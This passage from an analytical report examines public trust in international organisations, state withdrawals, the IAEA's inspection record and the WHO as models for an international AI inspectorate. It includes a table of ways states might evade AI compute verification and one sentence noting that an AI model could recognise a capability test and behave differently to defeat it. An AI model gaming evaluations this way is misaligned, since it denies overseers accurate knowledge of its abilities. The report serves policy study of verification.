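| From a say for powerful countries only to a say for citizens | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| From unequal to equal benefits for member states | +0.32 | +0.37 |
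| From solving few to solving most important problems | +0.29 | +0.39 |

Ratings also depended on the organisation's purpose. Americans gave lower ratings to an organisation that fought climate change than to one that kept the peace, and Germans gave lower ratings to one that promoted free trade. The estimates include only respondents who passed an attention check (66% of Americans and 54% of Germans).

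An effective AI inspectorate would probably have several unpopular features. It would need extensive power over its members and have to keep much of what it learned secret, and the few countries with advanced AI companies would want to control it. If the effects in the table add up, such an agency would score about 1.2 points lower than one with limited power, open decisions and a say for citizens. This is a considerable difference, since the least and most popular designs in the experiment were only about 1.7 points apart. Making an AI safety agency stronger could therefore make it less popular, although an explicit security purpose would help.

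Fair procedures may matter most when results are poor. In three survey experiments in Germany and Britain, with samples of 3,000, researchers described possible agreements to reduce cross-border air pollution. Telling people that the agreement would work well or badly hardly changed how fair they thought the negotiations had been. But people were less tolerant of a weak result when the procedure had also been poor. An AI agency cannot promise to prevent every accident, so it has a reason to give smaller states and independent experts a real role before the first one.

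These findings do not apply equally to all fields. A further experiment in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States asked about real organisations. The Stockholm University article *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* reports that every quality tested affected confidence in economic organisations. Only democratic procedures and democratic results affected confidence in security organisations, and none of the qualities affected confidence in climate organisations. The article suggests that people support the UN's climate body because of its goal, whatever they hear about how it works. AI safety might resemble either climate or security, depending on whether people see the agency as protecting the public or as helping one group of states to restrain another.

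### What follows a legitimacy crisis

Lower public confidence is a practical problem for an organisation only if it leads to consequences such as a smaller budget or fewer members. Sommerer, Agné and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Global Legitimacy Crises* for 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020. They identified crises from public attacks on each organisation in the news media, so a crisis here means a burst of open criticism by governments, campaigners or others, which may not change ordinary people's opinions.

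Some of the organisations had such crises and others never did. Sommerer and colleagues argue that a crisis can strengthen an organisation as well as weaken it, because it makes supporters act too. Members who had taken the organisation for granted may give it money or agree to reforms they had resisted. Whether a crisis does more harm or good depends partly on who is attacking the organisation and how it is built.

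The WTO shows that a loss of popularity may matter much less to an international organisation than the opposition of one powerful member. Large protests disrupted its meeting in Seattle in 1999, and critics around the world called it undemocratic, yet it gained about thirty members over the next 25 years, including China. The United States did more serious damage by blocking the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals court, which in December 2019 was left without the three judges it needed to hear a case. American officials of both parties thought the judges had exceeded their powers, but there was no widespread public anger behind the blockade.

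The UN's climate convention is their other detailed case. Its 2009 summit in Copenhagen failed to produce a binding treaty and drew severe criticism, but the same process produced the Paris Agreement six years later. That agreement demands less of countries, because it lets each one set its own emissions target. An AI treaty might similarly survive a crisis by asking less of its members, and counting its members or meetings would not show that it had weakened.

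### Why states withdraw

A state that is unhappy with an organisation can complain, withhold money, ignore its decisions or leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 488 exits since 1914, or four to five a year. Exits have therefore been rare, given that their book, *Exit from International Organizations*, covers 198 states and 534 organisations. They find that a state typically leaves when it is dissatisfied and its preferences have diverged from those of other members.

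They also see withdrawal as a form of bargaining. A government first tries to change the organisation from inside. If this fails, it threatens to leave, or leaves, to force a concession. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission in 2019 fits this description, as it followed the rejection of a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Leaving damages a state's reputation and can harm its cooperation with others in unrelated areas, which helps explain why many governments come back.

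One departure seldom destroys an organisation. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that a single exit often reflects only the leaving country's politics, and that the remaining members tend to adapt. *Between Crisis and Revival* found that the changes that follow exits and threats of exit often strengthen regional organisations.

These averages offer limited reassurance about AI. Most organisations have dozens of members, few of which are essential to their work. A treaty on frontier AI would depend on the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. If either left, the treaty would no longer cover many of the companies it was meant to control, and the other would have a strong reason to leave too, because continued restraint would put it at a disadvantage.

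### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump began his second term in January 2025 by ordering the United States out of the WHO and the Paris Agreement. In February he signed an order that ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and required a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the country belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025). In July the government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026.

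The largest step came on 7 January 2026, when the president ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. Many were small offices or programmes, but the list included the UN climate convention. It did not include the UN itself or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The administration said the listed bodies were wasteful or contrary to American interests.

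A president and a small group of advisers made these decisions by executive order, without a vote in Congress. American public opinion as a whole does not explain them. In the 2026 Pew survey, whose interviews began a month after the January order, 54% of Americans still viewed the UN favourably, only three points fewer than in 2025. The views of the wider American elite do not explain the decisions either, since they were among the most favourable to international organisations in the 2017–2019 interviews.

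Opinion within the president's party may have made the decisions to leave UN bodies politically safe. Fagan and Armeli report that 76% of American liberals but only 35% of conservatives had a favourable view of the UN, so leaving was unlikely to anger the voters he depended on. Those voters may have learned some of their dislike from Republican politicians, although the effects in the party experiment were weaker among Republicans than among Democrats. Most plausibly, conservative opinion allowed the president to withdraw but did not force him to.

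The history of US membership in UNESCO supports this reading. The United States left in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and announced its third departure two years later. Public attitudes to the UN did not reverse every time, but presidents disagreed about the agency's value. Party alone does not predict the decision, since George W. Bush, a Republican, took the country back in 2003.

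American law makes it much easier to leave a treaty than to join one. Joining requires the votes of two thirds of the Senate, which approved the climate convention in 1992. The Constitution does not say how the country leaves a treaty, and in practice presidents have often withdrawn alone. Joining an AI treaty would therefore take a broad coalition, while a single later president could end American participation. Public trust could help win the Senate vote and still do little to keep the country in the treaty.

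### From public opinion to state conduct

Public confidence does not by itself determine whether states remain in international organisations. In several well-known cases, states have left despite their citizens' confidence in the organisation or stayed despite their scepticism.

| Country and organisation | Public opinion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States and UN bodies | 54% favourable to the UN in 2026 | The president ordered withdrawal from dozens of them |
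| Philippines and the International Criminal Court | More confidence in international organisations than in Brazil, Germany, Russia or the United States | The government left in 2019 |
| Japan and the UN | 36% favourable in 2026 | Japan remains a member and one of the largest contributors |
| United Kingdom and the EU | Between 20% and 40% trusted the EU from 2003 to 2017 | The country left in 2020 after a referendum |

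The Philippine government left the International Criminal Court after the court's prosecutor began to examine killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. Duterte had a personal interest in leaving, and in 2025 the police arrested him and sent him to The Hague to face the court. Diplomatic influence and American protection give any Japanese government good reason to stay in the UN, whatever voters think of it.

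Britain is the exception, since voters there overruled a government that had campaigned to remain in the EU. The EU also affected people's lives far more visibly than most international bodies do, through migration, trade and law. Public distrust can evidently end a country's membership when the organisation is prominent and voters decide directly. Governments rarely hold referendums on technical agencies, so an AI agency would face this risk mainly if it became a major election issue.

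Four cases are too few to establish how often governments follow opinion, and all four attracted attention. Public support might also keep some withdrawals from ever being proposed. But the cases do show that a poll on an international AI agency would be weak evidence of what any particular government would do. The experiments on opinion also took place mainly in Western democracies, so the evidence is thinnest outside them, where it matters most. Dellmuth and Tallberg call for research there in *Public opinion and international organizations* (2025).

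A government can also remain a member without obeying the rules. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the "managerial" view that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom opposed: governments generally intend to keep the agreements they sign, so organisations achieve more through reporting, discussion and technical help than through sanctions. Legitimacy is very valuable in this view because a government is more likely to accept an organisation's criticism if it considers the procedure fair.

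Scholars who emphasise interest and power reply that governments keep agreements only when it suits them. The American cases favour this view, since neither misunderstanding of the rules nor a lack of legal expertise explains why the United States blocked the appointment of WTO judges or left the climate convention. But national interest alone cannot explain five changes of course over UNESCO, because the country's basic position in the world did not change that often. Policy depended on what each president saw as the country's interests.

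The managerial view is more convincing for states with fewer resources. Suppose an AI treaty required every member to report its large data centres and the chips inside them. A small country might send an incomplete report because nobody in its ministry knew how to count the chips, and an agency could solve this by sending an engineer. A major power might send an equally incomplete report to hide a military project. Advice would not fix this, so the agency would need inspectors with the right to visit the sites.

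## The IAEA: inspection among states that distrust each other

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have visited nuclear plants since the early 1960s, including plants in countries that regard each other as enemies. No other organisation has tried for so long to use inspection as a substitute for trust. The agency's record is mixed, and the inspectors' technical findings were right in several of the worst failures.

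### From the Baruch Plan to a bargain

The first American plan for controlling atomic energy went beyond inspection. In March 1946 a group of officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone would not make anyone feel safe, because the same mines and factories served peaceful and military purposes. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants, which would make any national plant of that kind a violation, whatever its purpose.

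Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and negotiate controls afterwards, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Soviet leaders also expected the United States to dominate the new authority, since most UN members were friendly to Washington. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan was never adopted.

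More trust might not have saved it. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and probably would not have given it up under any system of control. In Kydd's terms, the Americans may have faced a partner that preferred to race.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed something smaller in December 1953, in the speech that became known as "Atoms for Peace". The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who wrote the IAEA history *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), argues in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that countries design rules for a technology partly to claim leadership in it. Eisenhower's offer would spread American reactors and influence as well as controls.

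Under the 1957 Statute that created the IAEA, countries that wanted nuclear technology would receive equipment, training and advice, and in return would accept inspection of whatever the agency had helped them build. Other projects came under inspection only if the states involved asked for it. India objected that this system burdened poorer countries while the nuclear powers escaped it, and the Soviet Union supported India until the early 1960s. Roehrlich's book shows that both promoting and controlling nuclear technology caused constant friction within the agency, but also gave countries with very different aims a reason to belong.

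Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under inspection. The five states that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and did not have to admit inspectors. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for foreign competitors, so President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian plants to the same inspections. Negotiators also limited routine visits to agreed "strategic points" inside plants that the state had declared. This protected trade secrets, but it also meant that a state planning to cheat knew where inspectors would not look.

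### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material. A government declares what material it has, where it keeps it and how each plant works, and inspectors check the declaration. If a store began the year with 500 kg of uranium, received 200 kg and shipped 300 kg, inspectors should find 400 kg. They weigh and sample the contents, and call any difference "material unaccounted for". Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record who has moved what.

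To judge how much missing material would be dangerous, the agency also defines a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state could possibly make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. "Timely detection" means discovering a diversion before the state could turn the material into a weapon, so the deadline is shorter for material that needs less work. For uranium, the agency counts the weight of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share.

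| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

These figures are conventions, and some physicists think they are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. But governments agreed on them, so an inspector can report a shortfall in units every member understands.

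Measurement is never exact, which matters most at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, a loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could go undetected by measurement alone. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and frequent checks.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes the system's effectiveness to cross-checking. The agency compares a state's declaration with what inspectors collect and with other sources, such as journals, trade records and other governments. A state that lies in its declaration therefore has to make the lie fit all the other evidence. An internal database collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts sort them by country.

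The IAEA cannot itself punish a state that breaches its obligations. Its 35-nation Board of Governors can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. In *Nuclear Authority* (2015), the political scientist Robert Brown argues that the agency nevertheless gained real power because states needed judgments from neutral experts that they would never have accepted from a rival. On this account, inspection means a government no longer has to trust its enemy's word, but it still has to trust the inspectors to be competent and neutral.

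### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. They discovered that thousands of people had been working for years on enriching uranium for a bomb, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the enrichment equipment.

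Before the war, the agency verified what Iraq declared but never checked whether the declaration was complete. Israel distrusted Iraq enough to bomb its Osirak reactor in 1981, but the attack did not end the danger. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it turned Iraq's hesitant programme into a determined and secret one.

The shock of 1991 made governments accept much more intrusive inspections. In 1992 the Board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites and use intelligence supplied by member states. In 1997 it approved the model Additional Protocol, under which a state also declares its uranium mines, nuclear research and production of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

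More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force. Joining is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about easy treaties applies here, because most states under inspection have never wanted a bomb, and their good record is weak evidence of how the system copes with those that do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so its inspection requirements don't apply to them.

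### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk admitted their existence only in March 1993. Other African governments and his domestic opponents had good reason to suspect that the government, having lied for so long, was keeping some of the uranium.

De Klerk's government invited inspectors to go wherever they liked. The inspectors interviewed staff, examined the sealed shafts that engineers had dug for a nuclear test, and used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much uranium it had produced. The estimate was too imprecise to account for every kilogram, but it was consistent with the declared stock, and inspectors found no sign that anything was missing.

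Inspection worked in South Africa because the government wanted the world to believe it had disarmed. The Cold War had ended, Cuban troops had left Angola, and white rule was coming to an end, so the bombs had become useless or even harmful to the government. It disarmed for these reasons rather than because of the inspectors, who made the disarmament credible.

When North Korea first opened its nuclear complex at Yongbyon to inspectors in 1992, it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had much more. The IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, partly because of American satellite photographs. North Korea accused the agency of working for the United States and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the decision in June, a day before it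 was due to take effect.

Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two modern reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years and could confirm that it held. The freeze did not cover secret work elsewhere, and in October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium. The reactors were already years late, so the North Koreans had their own reason to think they had been cheated. The United States and its partners stopped the oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

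The inspectors detected North Korea's original lie with a few samples, which is strong evidence for the technique. But they could not impose consequences serious enough to change North Korea's mind, and neither China nor the United States was willing to do so by force.

### Iraq in 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with new powers from the Security Council. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Aluminium tubes that American officials had described as parts for enrichment machines were probably for rockets, and documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were fakes.

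Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and pointed out that the agency had underestimated Iraq before. The United States invaded that week. Its own investigators later confirmed that Iraq had ended the nuclear programme in 1991.

Cheney was right that the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before 1991. That failure had damaged the inspectors' credibility in Washington, although they had better tools and far wider access in 2003. A regulator's past mistakes can evidently make people doubt its later findings, even when those are correct. But distrust of the agency may have been more a convenient justification for the invasion than a cause of it, because several senior American officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the 1990s. If so, no evidence from inspectors would have prevented the invasion.

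The obstruction and spying of the 1990s, which Coe and Vaynman describe, had also made Iraq and the inspectors distrust each other. Iraq's earlier secrecy made its more cooperative behaviour in 2003 harder to believe.

### Iran from agreement to war

An Iranian exile group revealed in 2002 that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Years of sanctions and negotiation followed. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit enrichment to 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg for 15 years. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

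Inspectors received the widest access that any state had accepted without losing a war. They monitored uranium mines and centrifuge factories, used electronic seals, and could get into a disputed site within 24 days. The agreement did not require Western governments to trust Iran, and they didn't. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was staying within the limits.

President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. His main objections were that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its allies in the region. Inspection could not have addressed either objection. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons, and had stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors had been able to establish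 whether Iran was complying, but they could not assure Iran that the United States would keep its side of the deal if Iran did.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because it had failed to explain traces of nuclear material at old, undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American bombers joined nine days later. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said during the war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July. An agreement reached in Cairo in September to resume inspections collapsed after European governments brought back UN sanctions.

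The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Vice President J.D. Vance announced that inspectors would return to Iran (AFP, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). Grossi expected them to visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could do so only after a final deal (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

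They had still not returned five months later. In October Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). At the IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter.

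The most important gap concerns a stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but inspectors have not seen it since June 2025. They have lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of seals, images and visits that shows nobody has moved anything. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began.

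Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions allow, but not while the American president publicly threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. It also complains about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and insists that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Iran's envoy as arguing that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect. The four Western powers reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit.

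Iran's fear is reasonable, even if it also has other reasons for refusing. An attacker could use a report confirming the uranium's location to target it. In the model of verification and its costs, the harm from exposed secrets has grown from embarrassment to bombing. But a government that had decided to build a weapon would behave the same way, and one that had not might still find the uncertainty useful in negotiations. Outsiders therefore can't tell Iran's intentions from its refusal, and they had the same problem with Saddam Hussein.

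Doubts about the inspectors' neutrality add to the distrust. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, is a candidate for UN secretary-general. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) describes his platform as favourable to Trump and notes that Iran accuses him of partisanship. Because the United States can veto any candidate, Iran can argue that Grossi has a reason to favour American interests, even if the campaign has no effect on his work.

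### What an AI inspectorate could count

AI has no equivalent of plutonium, but training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a few companies know how to make. Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore start with hardware.

| What inspectors could count | How they might do it | How a state might evade them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, spot checks | Keep chips bought before the agreement, or smuggle new ones |
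| Data centres | Satellite and heat images, supplier records, visits | Use many small sites in place of a large one |
| Large training runs | Limits on links between chips, monitoring devices, reports from staff | Split a run between sites, or disguise it as ordinary use |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows directly from nuclear practice. The IAEA checks a plant's design for concealed ways of removing material, and similar checks could reveal a hidden room full of chips. Cameras could show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, some built into chips and others dependent on people, such as whistleblower protection. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has never been tested against a determined opponent.

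The very largest data centres are hard to keep secret, but developers are getting better at spreading training across smaller ones, which are harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments should track the chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on spotting the buildings. Baker and colleagues agree that dispersed training would weaken inspections and satellite surveillance, though tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers could still work.

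Any such system would have to start from an inventory of chips that companies and governments already own, and nobody has a complete one. Inspectors can reconstruct the past from good records if the owner cooperates, as they did in South Africa. Without that cooperation, a dispute over the opening declaration can last a long time, as it did with North Korea.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are being used for. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow data centres to run existing models but not to train very large new ones. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a user's question by itself. The treaty's technical body could therefore limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that they could still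 run existing models but not train very large new ones. The draft compares its monitoring to the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance.

Krawec asked what governments and researchers could do soon. She matched 24 IAEA tools to possible AI versions and discussed three in detail. She rated a public database of news, patents, company announcements and chip shipments as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without permission. She gave a medium rating to voluntary reporting by developers on matters such as accidents and test results. She gave a low rating to a confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre, because it would need a central authority with the power to demand it.

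These ratings are one researcher's judgment, but they follow a pattern that the nuclear cases support. Tools that require less of the inspected party are easier to introduce but can reveal less. A public database alone would not have revealed Iraq's secret programme. The IAEA's own database is useful because analysts can compare it with declarations and inspectors' measurements. Neither of these yet exists for AI on an international scale.

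### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Inspectors in South Africa could weigh the uranium from dismantled bombs, but no inspector could prove that a government had deleted its last copy of an AI model. A trained model is a file that, unlike uranium, can be copied. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues for this reason that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI, especially as developers release more models for anyone to download.

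This objection defeats any plan to account for existing models as the IAEA accounts for uranium. It is weaker against a plan to control the development of new models, because that requires chips, which are physical objects. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reply that advanced chips may not remain a bottleneck if the next breakthroughs depend less on computing power. Nobody can rule this out, and if it happens, counting chips will no longer be a good way to control new models.

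Private companies also lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises an argument that this makes the IAEA a poor model. The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because private companies run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and their governments require them to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors. West German and Japanese firms once worried about industrial secrets, as AI developers do now. The compromise that satisfied them limited what inspectors could see, and Iraq took advantage of those limits.

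A deeper problem is that AI has no agreed dangerous quantity. Laws already use computing power as a rough substitute. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days.

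Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today, but better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability. If the requirement halved every year, a state would need only 3,600 chips after three years to do what had once taken 29,000. Members would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on each reduction.

Timely detection has no stable equivalent for AI either. Monthly visits would give inspectors a good chance of catching a 100-day training run on 29,000 chips. A state that secretly used 290,000 chips could finish the same run in ten days, before the next visit. Inspectors should therefore check sites with more chips more often, and only continuous monitoring would be fast enough for the largest sites.

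Governments could try to limit AI systems' abilities directly. Horowitz and Kahn object that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees, so any line would be arbitrary. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Inspectors would then need a test of intelligence that rival companies and governments accepted. A model could defeat the test by recognising it and behaving differently, a problem that inspectors do not face when they weigh uranium.

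### For and against an IAEA for AI

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), and OpenAI suggested something similar. On 22 September 2026 leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore among the supporters. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

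Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that limits on AI will fail, as nuclear disarmament would, unless states can check each other's commitments. Supporters can accept this argument without believing that AI resembles uranium in every respect. Some would go further and confine the most dangerous research to a single international laboratory, as the Acheson–Lilienthal group wanted to do with dangerous nuclear plants. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, points out that inspectors would still have to look for forbidden projects outside the laboratory.

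Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, likes the idea of an IAEA for AI but sees its limits. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, he observed that everyone would have to see an AI agency as expert and neutral. He thought the IAEA largely met that standard on Iran, yet it had not stopped the attack. Good inspection can show a powerful state what its rival is doing without determining how that state responds.

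Opponents include people with direct experience of nuclear diplomacy. Grossi told a Russian state news agency in July 2026 that he was against global control of AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI agency modelled on the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

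The critics are right that nobody can safeguard software as the IAEA safeguards plutonium. The case for counting chips still holds as long as leading models need so many of them. But neither side says enough about a political difficulty that the IAEA's history reveals. The United States and the Soviet Union supported safeguards because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they remained free to build as many as they liked. They agreed to inspections of each other's arsenals later, in separate treaties. An effective AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, the two countries that a body modelled on the IAEA would be most likely to exempt.

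The American government has shown no interest in international AI regulation. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council on 23 September for international safety standards. The day before, Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, and that it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. His argument rests more on self-interest than on distrust, since a country that expects to win a race gains little from a promise that everyone will slow down.

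Krawec suggests studying whether the other half of the 1957 bargain, technical help in return for good behaviour, could work for AI. A country without its own AI industry might well open its data centres to inspectors in exchange for chips or access to the best models. But this offer would attract the countries whose membership matters least, because the United States already has both, and China has its own advanced models and is trying to make its own chips.

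## The WHO: authority that rests on information and consent

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency since 1948, warns governments about dangerous outbreaks but cannot investigate one without the affected country's permission. IAEA inspectors can measure what a state has declared, whereas WHO staff depend mostly on what health ministries tell them, along with news reports and tips from doctors and laboratories. They also cannot punish a government that hides an outbreak. The agency is useful only if governments report to it honestly and other governments believe its warnings.

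The WHO also controls little of its own money. Compulsory dues, known as assessed contributions, covered only 16% of its approved budget for 2020–21, according to the WHO (2025). Governments and foundations gave most of the rest voluntarily, usually earmarking it for a particular disease or country. A donor can fund polio vaccination, for example, while the team that looks for new diseases runs short of staff. In 2022 members agreed to raise dues in steps to half the core budget by 2030–31.

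### Reporting duties without penalties

The International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, set out what governments must report. By the 1990s the treaty covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and governments often concealed even these because reporting them could be ruinous. After India reported plague in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and refused its exports, costing it well over $1 billion.

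In 2005 governments replaced the short list of diseases with four questions about any health event: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. A government that answers yes to any two must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must also report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza.

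| Step | What the 2005 Regulations provide | If the government does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The government reports within 24 hours of its assessment | The WHO can use unofficial sources |
| Verification | The government answers the WHO's questions within 24 hours | The WHO can tell other governments if the risk is great enough |
| Investigation | The WHO offers to help on the spot | WHO staff cannot enter |
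| Declaration | The director-general consults the government and an expert committee, then decides | The director-general can declare an emergency anyway |
| Response | The WHO recommends measures to all countries | Governments can ignore the advice, but should explain stricter measures |

Until September 2025, the strongest warning the WHO could give was to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Amended Regulations then added a higher level, the pandemic emergency.

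The Regulations do not compensate a country for the harm it suffers when it reports an outbreak honestly. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government promptly reported it. Dozens of countries then barred travellers from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. These bans gave health ministers a reason to delay reporting the next variant.

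### Smallpox and SARS

The WHO achieved its greatest success, the eradication of smallpox, while its two most powerful members trusted each other very little. The Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed the effort in 1958. The Soviet Union and its allies had walked out of the WHO in 1949 and 1950 and had only recently begun to return. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, the United States supplied money and experts, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the intensified campaign that began in 1967. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977.

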